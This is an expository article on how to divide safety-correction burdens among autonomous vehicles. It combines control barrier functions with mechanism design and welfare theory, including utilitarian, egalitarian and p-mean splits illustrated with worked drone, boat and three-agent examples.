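# Social choice and mechanism design for sharing the cost of safety corrections among autonomous agents

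## Background: agents, safety corrections and private costs

Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles that share a space can have plans that are safe individually but unsafe together. At least one of them then has to give way, and its owner bears a burden such as lost time, used battery charge or a missed appointment. This subject, between control engineering and economics, concerns how to divide that burden among agents with different owners when only the owner of each agent knows how much a detour would hurt.

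Two drones are on course to collide above a street. One is carrying a parcel and the other is filming a wedding. They can avoid the collision if either one turns or if each turns a little. A full turn would cost the delivery company, say, €4 in time and battery. If the camera drone made the full turn, the photographer would miss the couple coming out of the door, a loss the photographer puts at €30. The prices are made up, but the contrast comes from *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* by Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), who interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies about what a drone traffic system would have to do.

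Competing drone delivery companies already share airspace. Wing (2025) announced that it and Flytrex had begun exchanging their planned flights in Texas and adjusting paths automatically. According to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace near Dallas in January and February 2026, with no conflicts by Flytrex's count.

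That figure doesn't show who had to change plans or at what cost. Jessen (2025) writes in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* that drone traffic management, as currently implemented, accepts flights first come, first served. In his simulation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 40 flights booked through two service providers all needed new plans at nearly the same time. One flight he tracked failed every time under normal conditions, but its chances improved as he slowed the other provider's connection. Network speed therefore helped decide who flew, while the cost of changing plans played no part.

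### The correction and its parts

An agent's nominal plan is the control action it would take if it did not have to avoid the others. The parcel drone's nominal plan is to fly straight ahead at cruising speed. The safety correction is the total change to the agents' nominal plans that a shared safety constraint requires.

Most of this vocabulary follows Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*. They measure the correction with a control barrier function, a function of the agents' states that sets a condition on their controls. The system stays safe if the controls always meet this condition. The safety deficit, S, is the amount by which the agents' nominal plans together fall short of it. Agent i's share, Δ_i, is its contribution to closing the deficit, and the shares must add up to at least S. Shares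 are measured by their effect on the safety condition, not in degrees of turn, so a well-placed drone may contribute a lot with a small movement.

The private cost, C_i, is what agent i loses by contributing its share. A payment, p_i, is the money or credits the agent hands over, and is negative when the agent receives them. Agents can bargain only over how to divide the burden. Seuken and colleagues treat a minimum level of safety as a hard constraint on any market for airspace, partly because an operator that causes a large accident may go bankrupt and leave others with the damage.

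### Two questions

Suppose first that everyone can see the true costs, €4 and €30. Choosing the best division is then a question of social choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study of how to combine individual inputs, such as votes or levels of welfare, into a collective decision. If the aim is the lowest total cost, the parcel drone should turn. Someone who cares about how evenly the burden falls might disagree, particularly if the same company gives way every Saturday. A welfare objective is a rule that ranks the possible divisions by the costs they put on all agents, and the choice of objective is a value judgement that engineering cannot settle.

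Ranking divisions in this way requires comparing different agents' losses. Adding €4 to €30 means counting a euro lost by the company the same as a euro lost by the photographer, and finding the agent with the highest cost means comparing the levels of their losses. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that comparisons of welfare between people have no meaning. He proved that without them, no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen allowed such comparisons, which makes it possible to meet the conditions. Comparing losses of fuel and minutes looks easier to defend than comparing happiness, but it is still open to objection. Seuken and colleagues discuss people who object to airspace auctions because a euro means less to a rich operator than to a poor one.

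In practice, the planner doesn't know the true costs, only what the operators report, and the operators know how their reports will be used. Suppose the rule is that the drone with the lower reported cost turns, with no payment. If the delivery company reports €40 instead of its true cost of €4, the photographer, who honestly reported €30, has to turn, and resolving the conflict costs €30 instead of €4.

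Mechanism design studies how to reach a good division from reports like these. A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports or bids into shares and payments. The general idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who described a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared, illustrates the same problem with farmers splitting the cost of a drainage system and adult siblings splitting the care of their parents. The farmers have a reason to understate how much the drains matter to them, and the siblings have a reason to overstate how busy they are.

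### What an agent is trying to maximise

To predict what an operator will report, one needs a statement of what the operator wants. The usual one is

u_i = −C_i(Δ_i) − p_i

that is, utility equals minus the agent's own cost minus its payment. If the photographer pays the delivery company €10 to turn, the photographer's utility is −10 and the company's is −4 + 10 = 6. Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, use this form for aircraft that share a landing corridor, and they allow the payment to be either money or an adjustment to an operator's priority in later landings. Corbin and colleagues write the same trade from the other side, as the value of being spared the correction minus the price paid for it.

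The formula, minus cost minus payment, assumes that an operator would exchange a detour for money or credits at some rate, and that this rate doesn't depend on how much the operator has already paid or has left. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. The assumption seems reasonable for a company with thousands of flights a month, but not for a hobbyist who can't afford to bid. It doesn't fit an air ambulance at all, and the stakeholders in Seuken and colleagues agreed that emergency and police flights should have priority outright. The formula also leaves out malice, so it would not predict that an operator might accept a costly detour just to clog the airspace that a competitor needs.

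The assumption matters because few truthful rules exist without it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, when agents may rank three or more options in any order, the only rule under which honesty is always an agent's best strategy is dictatorship, in which one agent, picked in advance, always gets its way. Some ways around this result need no money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Hervé Moulin that choosing the median peak is truthful when each agent's preferences have a single peak and fall away on either side of it. But most of the work on safety corrections uses payments.

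### Four properties of a mechanism

A mechanism is truthful, or strategyproof, if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Tossing a coin to decide which drone turns is truthful because the reports make no difference, but it costs €17 on average when €4 would do. Truthfulness alone is therefore easy to achieve, and the difficulty is combining it with a good division. Truthfulness is useful because operators need not spend effort guessing what the others will say, and the planner receives reports reliable enough to plan with.

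A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no single agent can gain by changing its own. Suppose operators report in whole euros, the drone with the lower report turns, and the other operator pays that lower amount to the operator whose drone turns, with a coin toss for ties. If the company reports €10 and the photographer €11, the company's drone turns and the company comes out €6 ahead. Had it reported €12, it would have kept its course but owed the photographer €11. The photographer pays €10. Had the photographer reported €9, the photographer's drone would have had to turn, losing the photographer €30 and bringing in only €9. Neither can gain by changing its report, so this is an equilibrium. Both reports are false, but the right drone turns. Reports of €8 and €9 are also an equilibrium, with a different payment. This is one reason why the existence of an equilibrium is a weaker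 guarantee than truthfulness, since the operators still have to find one, and the same one.

Budget balance means that the payments among the agents add up to zero, with no surplus or subsidy. The €10 that the photographer pays the company meets this condition. If the traffic authority paid the company instead, somebody would have to fund the authority. A surplus is also a problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that returning it to the participants can remove their incentive to be honest, while throwing it away is wasteful.

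Agents should also be willing to take part, which requires that none be worse off inside the mechanism than outside it. Whether that holds depends on what would happen otherwise. If the alternative is a coin toss, the photographer expects to lose €15 and the company €2, and both gain from the €10 deal. If the alternative is first come, first served and the photographer booked first, the photographer loses nothing by staying out and will not pay €10 for a right they already have. A regulator can prevent refusals by making participation compulsory, but the photographer would still have a grievance.

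These properties conflict with one another. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can be truthful, leave everyone willing to take part, and always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. For safety corrections, which properties can be combined depends mainly on the form of the costs and on whether outside money is allowed.

### Who holds the private cost

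When an autonomous vehicle takes a detour, the cost falls on whoever is using the vehicle, and who that is varies. For a parcel delivery, it is the operator, who knows the delivery windows and the penalties for missing them. For a warehouse robot or a survey aircraft, it is more likely a mission planner, either a person or software, that has information about which task comes next and how late it may start. In an air taxi, much of the cost falls on the passenger, who may have a train to catch, and the operator finds out only if the passenger mentions it.

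The best evidence on why such costs stay hidden comes from airlines. When bad weather or congestion cuts an airport's capacity, some flights must wait, and airlines could save money by swapping slots so that the least urgent flights wait longest. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, a delay may be cheap for one flight and very expensive for another because passengers have connections or the crew is close to its legal limit on working hours. Airlines keep these costs secret for fear that competitors would use the information. This secrecy has hampered swaps between airlines, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on the EU-funded SlotMachine project. *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (2022) states that, because of this secrecy, optimising take-offs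 and landings across airlines is not currently possible. Corbin and colleagues expect autonomous agents to be similarly reluctant to disclose their valuations, which can reveal mission priorities or a competitive strategy.

SlotMachine used cryptography to address the fear of disclosure. Several computers jointly evaluate the candidate flight lists, and none of them ever sees all the airlines' inputs. But encryption doesn't make those inputs truthful, and an auction for slots would still rely on airlines reporting their delay costs accurately. The project therefore added a market in which an airline earns credits for accepting extra delay and spends them to move a flight forward.

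Some costs stay hidden simply because nobody has worked them out. A food delivery service, for example, learns what it needs only shortly before take-off, and Seuken and colleagues say it would be impractical to ask any operator to price every possible flight path. Models usually limit private information to something manageable. In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026), which deals with agents that must reach their goals without colliding, each agent's only private information is a single number, its cost per step.

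### An example with three agents

The same simplification makes it possible to compare rules by hand. Three agents are on conflicting courses, and their nominal plans fall short of the safety constraint by S = 12 units. They must choose shares Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, none of them negative, with

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ ≥ 12.

Agent i's cost is

C_i(Δ_i) = ½ · a_i · Δ_i²,  with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2, a₃ = 2.

Because the cost is quadratic, doubling an agent's share of the correction quadruples its cost. A small additional correction costs agent i about a_i · Δ_i per unit, which rises with the amount the agent has already taken on. The coefficient a_i measures how costly it is for the agent to be corrected.

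| Agent | a | Cost of 3 units | Cost of 6 units | Cost of all 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 18 | 72 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 36 | 144 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 36 | 144 |

All costs are in one currency, money or credits, so they can be added and compared. The nominal plans, the 12 units and the cost formula are common knowledge, but the value of a_i is private. Agent 1 knows that a₁ = 1, while the planner and the other agents have only its report. If agent 1 reported a₁ = 2, they could not distinguish it from its neighbours. Agents 2 and 3 really are alike, so it is easy to check whether a rule treats equals equally.

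## How a safety constraint becomes a burden that can be divided

The 12 units that the three agents must share come out of a calculation that starts from an ordinary distance. Suppose two vehicles at positions r₁ and r₂ must stay at least d metres apart, and define

h = |r₁ − r₂|² − d².

The vehicles are far enough apart as long as h ≥ 0. This condition applies to their positions, but a controller can only set their control inputs. A control barrier function converts it into a condition on those inputs.

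### From a distance to a condition on the controls

The basic barrier condition is

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, with κ a positive constant. While h is large it may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it shrinks, and at zero it may not fall at all. The function h counts as a control barrier function if some available control meets the condition in every safe state. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain, the guarantee of safety also assumes that the controller varies smoothly enough with the state. They add that no universal formula exists for finding such a function.

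Basing h on distance alone often fails the test. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two aircraft that face each other at almost exactly the minimum separation. Here h ≥ 0, but the aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and no permitted turn or climb is fast enough to keep them safely apart. The paper therefore redefines h as the smallest separation that would occur if both aircraft flew a fixed evasive manoeuvre from now on. For robots with brakes, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) limits the approach speed instead. Two robots that can each brake at 1 m/s² and have 8 metres to spare may approach each other at no more than √(2·2·8), or about 5.7 m/s.

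A further difficulty is that the controls may not appear in ḣ at all. In a cruise-control example from Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, h is the gap to the car in front, less a minimum. Its derivative is the difference between the two speeds, whereas the controller sets acceleration, which only shows up in the second derivative. Xiao and Belta therefore build a chain:

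ψ₀ = h,  ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + α₁(ψ₀),  ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁),

and so on until the control appears. If the controller keeps the last function in the chain at or above zero, the one before it cannot cross zero, and the same argument runs back to h. This is a high-order control barrier function. It works only if all the earlier functions are non-negative at the start. A car that is already at the minimum gap and still closing in fails this requirement whatever α₁ is.

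With α₁(s) = κ₁s and α₂(s) = κ₂s, the condition for a chain of two steps is

ḧ + (κ₁ + κ₂)ḣ + κ₁κ₂h ≥ 0.

For most vehicle models ḧ is linear in the controls. Moving everything else to the right-hand side leaves

A·u ≥ b.

Here u lists the controls of all the agents, as is standard in control engineering, and does not stand for utility. The entry A_i is agent i's control authority, meaning how strongly its control affects the safety condition. The number b is the requirement set by the current positions and speeds.

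Corbin and colleagues compute the safety deficit by inserting the nominal controls, û:

S = b − A·û.

If S ≤ 0, nobody has to change anything. Otherwise agent i's share is Δ_i = A_i(u_i − û_i), the change in its control multiplied by its authority. Subtracting A·û from both sides of A·u ≥ b gives

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ≥ S.

### Two boats that can only steer

Corbin and colleagues tested their method on robots that move at constant speed and can only steer. The same formulas can be worked by hand for two small survey boats that each travel at 1 m/s and must stay at least 7 metres apart. Boat 1 heads east and boat 2 heads west. When they detect each other, boat 2 is 7 metres east and 6 metres north of boat 1. If both hold their course, they will pass 6 metres apart, a metre too close.

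At this moment h = 7² + 6² − 7² = 36. The boats approach each other at 2 m/s along the east-west line, so ḣ = −2·7·2 = −28. Take κ₁ = κ₂ = 1. Then ψ₁ = −28 + 36 = 8, and the starting requirement holds. Let u_i be boat i's rate of turn to the right, in radians per second. Differentiating once more gives ḧ = 8 + 12u₁ + 12u₂, where the 8 is twice the square of the relative speed. The barrier condition becomes

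8 + 12u₁ + 12u₂ − 2·28 + 36 ≥ 0, or 12u₁ + 12u₂ ≥ 12.

Each boat's nominal plan is to go straight, so û = 0 and the deficit S is 12, the same as in the three-agent example. One boat could close the deficit alone by turning right at 1 radian (57 degrees) per second, or each could turn at half that rate.

S is measured in square metres per second squared, but a boat's owner cares about turning and the delay it causes. Suppose owner i's cost of turning is ½·w_i·(u_i − û_i)². In terms of the share Δ_i, this cost is ½·(w_i/A_i²)·Δ_i², so the coefficient a_i in the three-agent example equals w_i/A_i². This coefficient combines a private preference, w_i, with control authority, A_i, which anyone who knows the positions and headings can compute. Agents 2 and 3 could have a = 2 because they dislike turning twice as much as agent 1 does, or because they are just as willing to turn but have less authority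 by a factor of √2.

The size of the deficit also depends on how the barrier function was tuned before the encounter. With κ₁ = κ₂ = 2 instead of 1, the boats' deficit is −40, and they could hold their course for another half second before any boat had to turn. So whoever tunes the function influences how much burden there is to divide and when it arises.

The burden also depends on the nominal plans. If boat 2 had already planned to turn right at 0.25 radians per second, S would be 12 − 3 = 9, and with an equal split each boat would have to add 0.375 radians per second to its plan. If boat 2 had instead declared a straight course, its share would be 6 units, and the turn it had secretly planned would count towards them. It would have to add only 0.25 radians per second, while boat 1 would have to add 0.5. Because the formula treats û as known, an operator who can misdeclare a plan can shift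 the burden without lying about costs.

### Why safety leaves the division open

The safety condition depends only on the sum of the shares. If the shares add up to S and every agent delivers at least its own, then adding up the contributions gives A·(u − û) ≥ S, which is equivalent to the original constraint A·u ≥ b. A split of 12 and 0 protects the boats as well as one of 6 and 6. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, prove that any split preserves safety, even one that changes from moment to moment, provided each agent can execute its share.

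Sah and Keshavan, though, divide the whole requirement b equally, not just the shortfall S. Each boat's share is then 6 units. If boat 2 has already planned its gentle right turn, that plan covers 3 of its 6 units, so it has to add only 3, while boat 1 has to add 6. Dividing the shortfall of 9 equally would make each boat add 4.5. Both methods are safe, but only Sah and Keshavan's gives boat 2 individual credit for a plan that happened to help.

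### Many conflicts, one number

Four agents form six pairs, and each pair has its own distance condition, h_k ≥ 0. To get a single deficit, Corbin and colleagues need a single function. The smallest of the h_k would do, since all pairs are safe if the closest one is. But the minimum has a kink wherever two pairs tie, and the barrier condition needs derivatives. They therefore use a smooth minimum,

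H̃ = −(1/λ) · ln Σ exp(−λh_k),

where λ sets how sharply the function follows the true minimum. H̃ never exceeds the smallest h_k, so keeping it non-negative keeps every pair safe. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, show that it falls short of the true minimum by at most ln N/λ for N constraints.

That gap adds caution. Corbin and colleagues' robots had to stay at least 12 centimetres apart. With λ = 100, three of them in an equilateral triangle would have to stay about 16 centimetres apart. Corbin and colleagues don't report their λ, so the extra margin in their experiment is unknown.

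A larger λ reduces the caution but, according to *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026), makes the derivative of the merged function large at the kinks. In a high-order condition this increases the deficit, because differentiating H̃ twice produces a term equal to −λ times the variance of the pairs' rates ḣ_k, weighted towards the closest pairs. If two pairs of boats tie, with rates of −28 and −20, the variance is 16, so λ = 1 adds 16 units to S, more than the whole deficit in the two-boat example. Lowering λ to 0.1 cuts the addition to 1.6, but the boats must then keep almost half a metre further apart.

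Merging the constraints also obscures which agents are in conflict with each other. As Molnar and Ames show, the slope of H̃ is a weighted average of the slopes of the individual constraints. An agent's authority over the merged condition is therefore an average over its conflicts, and the terms can cancel. For a boat between two others, a right turn may ease the conflict with one neighbour exactly as much as it worsens the conflict with the other. The boat's A_i is then zero, even though it is in conflict with both neighbours.

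Unrelated conflicts also end up in the same sum. Corbin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may put agents from independent conflicts into one auction, and they leave separating them to future work. If two pairs of boats are at risk of colliding at opposite ends of a harbour, a turn at the western end counts towards a deficit that arose partly at the eastern end. The western boats could make the whole correction while the eastern pair kept approaching each other, until the smooth minimum gave the eastern pair more weight. The guarantee still holds formally, as long as the eastern boats can turn hard enough by then. But this way of dividing the burden is hard to defend, because some owners bear part of the burden for conflicts that don't involve their boats.

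The alternative is to keep one constraint per pair of agents. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) do this in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* because they regard a single barrier for many agents as hard to define, and because looking only at the least safe pair neglects the others. This creates several deficits, and one turn can count towards more than one of them. Molnar and Ames point out that the constraints may also be impossible to meet together, even when each is easy to meet alone. Remy and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing violations at a penalty. This gives up the safety guarantee, but it is reasonable for their purpose of learning from traffic data how human drivers share responsibility.

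### Shares that an agent cannot deliver

Real boats have a maximum rate of turn. If it is 0.6 radians per second, each boat in the example can contribute at most 7.2 units, so the boats can split the 12 units 6 and 6 but not 10 and 2. If it is 0.4, the two together can contribute only 9.6 units, so no division of the 12 is safe. Corbin and colleagues do not yet include these limits in their method.

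The problem is common in crowded scenes. Sah and Keshavan simulated groups of 6 to 12 vehicles that could accelerate only along their heading. When the vehicles split each constraint equally, at least one of them was assigned a share it could not carry out at about half of all control steps. Using a linear programme to search for a split that the vehicles could carry out reduced this to about 6%. Retuning the barrier function helps in some cases, since smaller values of κ make the vehicles react earlier. But Sah and Keshavan prove that, in the standard construction, tuning changes only what the condition requires, not the control authority the agents have to meet it.

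Authority can be very small where the danger is greatest. If the boats are 10 metres apart along the east-west line and half a metre apart sideways, they meet almost head-on. The deficit is then 20.75 units, and each boat's authority drops from 12 to 1. Closing the deficit would take a combined turning rate of 20.75 radians per second, more than three full circles every second. If the boats meet exactly head-on, A is zero and no rate of turn satisfies the condition, because the first moments of a turn barely change how fast the boats approach each other.

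Corbin and colleagues compute each agent's new control as the smallest change that delivers its share. For a boat with only a rudder, this change is its share Δ_i divided by its authority A_i, which grows without limit as A_i approaches zero. When A_i is exactly zero, their formula returns no change, and the share goes undelivered. A boat that points straight at another has no authority, even if the other boat has plenty, so a rule based only on the owners' preferences can assign the correction to the one boat that can't make it. Their conversion from avoidance credits to shares does not account for A_i.

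This weakness comes from the high-order construction and appears even in very simple systems. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints*, consider a vehicle on a line that must stay between −1 and 1, with h = 1 − x². At the midpoint, the control has no influence on the condition. If the vehicle is moving fast enough, the computed control tends to infinity as the vehicle nears the midpoint, even though that point is as far as possible from both walls. Ong and colleagues fix this by using the higher-order term only when the vehicle is approaching a wall too fast. *Constant-Sum High-Order Barrier Functions for Safety Between Parallel Boundaries* (2025) uses a separate constraint for each wall. The more general repair in *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) works if the points where the control has no influence lie away from the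 edge of the safe region. It doesn't cover head-on boats, because their controls have no influence even when they are exactly 7 metres apart. Ong and colleagues' method doesn't cover them either, since it requires that a vehicle never be approaching too fast at a point where its control has no influence.

### A deficit that changes during the manoeuvre

The deficit describes a single instant. Return to the first two boats, with S = 12, and suppose that each makes half of the required correction at every moment and would otherwise continue straight on its current heading. After t seconds the deficit is

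S(t) = (20 + 8t)·e^(−t) − 8.

The deficit falls to 2.3 after one second and reaches zero after about 1.35 seconds. If boat 1 does all the turning, the deficit after one second is about a fifth higher, because the boats are no longer moving in exactly opposite directions and their lower relative speed reduces the helpful term that began as 8. So every executable split is equally safe at a given instant, but the choice of split changes how much burden remains to be divided a moment later.

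Corbin and colleagues hold an auction when a conflict begins or when the agents involved change. Between auctions, each agent keeps its fraction of the burden, and its actual share rises and falls with S. This saves computation, but agents have to bid without knowing the total burden of the manoeuvre, which could be a one-second correction or a long detour. Corbin and colleagues propose adding predictions of S in later work. Sah and Keshavan's test of whether a split is executable has a similar limit, because a split that every agent can carry out now may lead to a state in which no split works. The three-agent example avoids these difficulties by holding S at 12 and assuming that each agent can deliver any share.

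## The welfare objective: which split counts as socially optimal

Because the deficit is fixed at 12 units and every agent can deliver any share, all divisions are equally safe and differ only in what they cost the agents. Corbin and colleagues call a division socially optimal if it maximises the sum of the agents' private valuations of avoidance credit, a divisible claim to be spared correction. *Paying for Space* likewise judges the use of shared airspace by total valuation. If each agent values being spared a cost at exactly that cost, maximising total valuation minimises total cost. But "socially optimal" is defined only relative to a welfare objective, and other objectives lead to different divisions of the same 12 units.

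### The lowest total cost

The utilitarian split minimises C₁ + C₂ + C₃ while the shares add up to 12. To find it, start from equal shares of 4. A little more correction would cost agent 1 about 4 per unit and agents 2 and 3 about 8 per unit, since the marginal cost is a_i · Δ_i. Moving a tenth of a unit from agent 2 to agent 1 therefore saves about 0.4. Moves like this keep lowering the total until the marginal costs are equal:

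a₁Δ₁ = a₂Δ₂ = a₃Δ₃ = μ.

The shares are then μ, μ/2 and μ/2. They add up to 2μ, so μ = 6 and the shares are 6, 3 and 3. The costs are 18, 9 and 9, or 36 in total. The number μ is also roughly what one more unit of deficit would cost the group.

For other cost functions, the same condition holds among the agents that contribute. An agent whose first unit would cost more than μ contributes nothing. For example, if the costs of the two drones above the street grow in proportion to the turn, the parcel drone makes the whole turn. A full turn costs the delivery company €4 and the photographer €30, so every degree is cheaper for the parcel drone.

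Equalising marginal costs minimises total cost only if each agent's marginal cost rises with its share. Marginal cost may fall instead. For example, once the camera drone has missed the couple coming out of the door, a longer detour adds little to the photographer's loss. Total cost is then usually lower if one drone is disturbed a lot than if two are disturbed a little, and a split that equalises marginal costs can be the worst one available. Corbin and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each additional unit of credit is worth less to an agent than the last.

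### From the total to the highest cost

The utilitarian split costs agent 1 twice as much as either neighbour. The egalitarian split minimises the highest individual cost. While one agent's cost exceeds the others', shifting some of its share to them lowers the maximum, so in this example all three costs end up equal. Setting ½ · a_i · Δ_i² to the same value for every agent makes the shares proportional to 1/√a_i, which gives about 4.97, 3.51 and 3.51 units, at a cost of 12.35 each.

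Both splits belong to one family. Choose a number p ≥ 1 and minimise

C₁^p + C₂^p + C₃^p.

At p = 1, the objective is the total cost. A larger p gives large costs more weight, and as p grows without limit, only the largest cost matters. For quadratic costs, each optimal share is proportional to a_i^(−p/(2p − 1)). The exponent is −1 at p = 1 and −2/3 at p = 2, and it approaches −1/2 as p grows.

| Division | Shares | Costs | Total cost | Highest cost |
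|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (p = 1) | 6, 3, 3 | 18, 9, 9 | 36 | 18 |
| Intermediate (p = 2) | 5.31, 3.35, 3.35 | 14.10, 11.19, 11.19 | 36.48 | 14.10 |
| Egalitarian (very large p) | 4.97, 3.51, 3.51 | 12.35, 12.35, 12.35 | 37.06 | 12.35 |
| Equal shares | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 16, 16 | 40 | 16 |

Moving from p = 1 to p = 2 achieves more than two-thirds of the possible reduction in the highest cost, while adding less than half as much to the total cost as the egalitarian split does. Equal shares lead to a higher maximum cost and a higher total cost than the egalitarian split, and no p ≥ 1 produces equal shares. Dividing the correction equally does not divide the burden equally, because the same 4 units cost agent 2 twice as much as agent 1.

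*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) gives a reason to stop at p = 2 in a related problem, where two agents divide indivisible chores and each agent's costs are rescaled so that doing everything costs 1. When p is at least 2, any envy an agent still feels would vanish if it could drop a single chore, but this can fail when p is below 2. The threshold doesn't carry over directly to safety corrections, because a correction is divisible and its costs here are not rescaled.

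### Why a product of costs misbehaves

For goods, the standard compromise between maximising total utility and maximising the minimum is to maximise the Nash product, which is the product of the agents' utilities. Eckart and colleagues illustrate its appeal with ten goods that one agent values at 1 each and another at a billion each. Maximising the sum gives all ten to the second agent, while maximising the lower utility gives nine to the first. Maximising the product gives each agent five, because multiplying one agent's values by a billion multiplies the product of every division by a billion and leaves the ranking unchanged. Engineers call this objective proportional fairness. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) describes it as the α = 1 case of a family of objectives that approaches max-min fairness as α grows.

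There is no such compromise for burdens. If the planner minimises the product of the three costs, any split in which one agent does nothing is optimal, because the product is zero. Shares of 12, 0 and 0 therefore tie with 0, 12 and 0, and with 0, 6 and 6. If the planner instead maximises the product, equal shares are best among those that add up to exactly 12, with a product of 8 · 16 · 16 = 2,048, compared with 1,458 for the utilitarian split. But the product rises as the agents' costs rise, and the safety constraint only requires the shares to add up to *at least* 12. If every agent swerved by 100 units, the product would be far higher. The planner would have to rule out wasteful divisions first and then choose the one with the highest product from the rest.

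*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) proves that the efficient divisions at which the product of costs is stationary are the competitive ones, in which each agent must take on chores worth a set amount at common prices and picks those it minds least. There may be several such divisions. In an example from *Algorithms for Competitive Division of Chores* (2019), two agents divide two chores, and the second agent owes twice as much work as the first. In one competitive division, each agent does one chore. In another, the first agent also does a quarter of the second agent's chore. Only the second division is even a local maximum of the product, so a planner could not find both by maximizing the product and would still have to choose between them.

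Eckart and colleagues divide each agent's cost by what the entire burden would cost it, so that the result, like the product's, doesn't depend on the units in which each agent's cost is measured. Taking all 12 units would cost 72 for agent 1 and 144 for each of the others. After division, a share of Δ_i costs every agent Δ_i²/144. The three agents now have identical cost functions, so every p ≥ 1 gives them 4 units each. The rescaling removes a₁, a₂ and a₃ from the problem, so the split no longer reflects that the same share costs agent 1 less.

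Their rescaling does provide a guarantee for divisible chores whose costs add up. Minimising the rescaled objective with p = 2 ensures that none of three agents bears more than about 58% of what the whole burden would cost it. Eckart and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the unscaled costs can guarantee a limit below 100%. The utilitarian split comes close to 100% if the other two agents have a = 100 instead of 2, because agent 1 then makes 11.8 of the 12 units of correction.

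### The case for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding costs up in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves restates Harsanyi's two theorems in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

One of them concerns an impartial observer who must choose a split without knowing which agent it will turn out to be. With a one-in-three chance of being each agent, the observer expects a cost of 12 under the utilitarian split, 12.35 under the egalitarian split and 13.33 under equal shares, so an observer who wants the lowest expected cost chooses the utilitarian split. The other theorem, which involves no observer, assumes that each individual ranks gambles by expected utility, that the overall ranking does so too, and that a gamble is better overall whenever it is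 at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The overall ranking must then be given by a sum of individual utilities, once each utility is on a suitable scale.

The last assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose two operators can either toss a coin to decide who takes a €20 detour or each take a detour costing €10.50. Both prefer the toss, since each expects to lose only €10, so the assumption implies that the toss is better overall. Yet the toss is certain to leave one of them with the whole loss. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the assumption here.

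Harsanyi's argument uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are defined by an agent's choices between gambles. These equal money costs only for a risk-neutral operator. If an operator's aversion to a cost instead grows with the square of that cost, and the operator doesn't know which agent it will be, it would minimise the average squared cost, which is the objective with p = 2. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports minimising the sum of money costs for a large fleet, to which one detour is a small loss, but it supports a higher p for a hobbyist who fears a single large loss.

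Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown only that the overall good is a sum of these utilities, and that well-being might be some other quantity. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" never referred to one precise numerical scale, so Harsanyi had no independent quantity to miss. On Greaves's view the dispute is about the meaning of words. For an engineer it becomes a choice of units, because deciding whether "cost" means euros or the square of euros partly determines p.

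### The case for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls used the same thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the maximin principle, which permits inequalities only if they improve the position of the least well off. For the three agents, maximin selects the egalitarian split.

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, finds two reasons in Rawls for such extreme caution. An entire life is at stake, and nobody behind the veil of ignorance can assign probabilities to the positions they may occupy. The first reason is weak for a drone that has to swerve. The second has some force, since an operator agreeing to a traffic rule doesn't know how often its own aircraft will be the one that can correct cheaply. Arrow replies that Harsanyi's utilities already include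 any aversion to risk, so adding more caution counts that aversion twice. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes his principle of fairness from the rule for choice under uncertainty and gives reasons for the principle that don't depend on the rule.

Arrow also points out that Rawls meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for single decisions about who gets what, so applying them to each near-collision goes further than Rawls did. A Rawlsian could accept the utilitarian split in every encounter if the worst-off operator fared well under the system as a whole.

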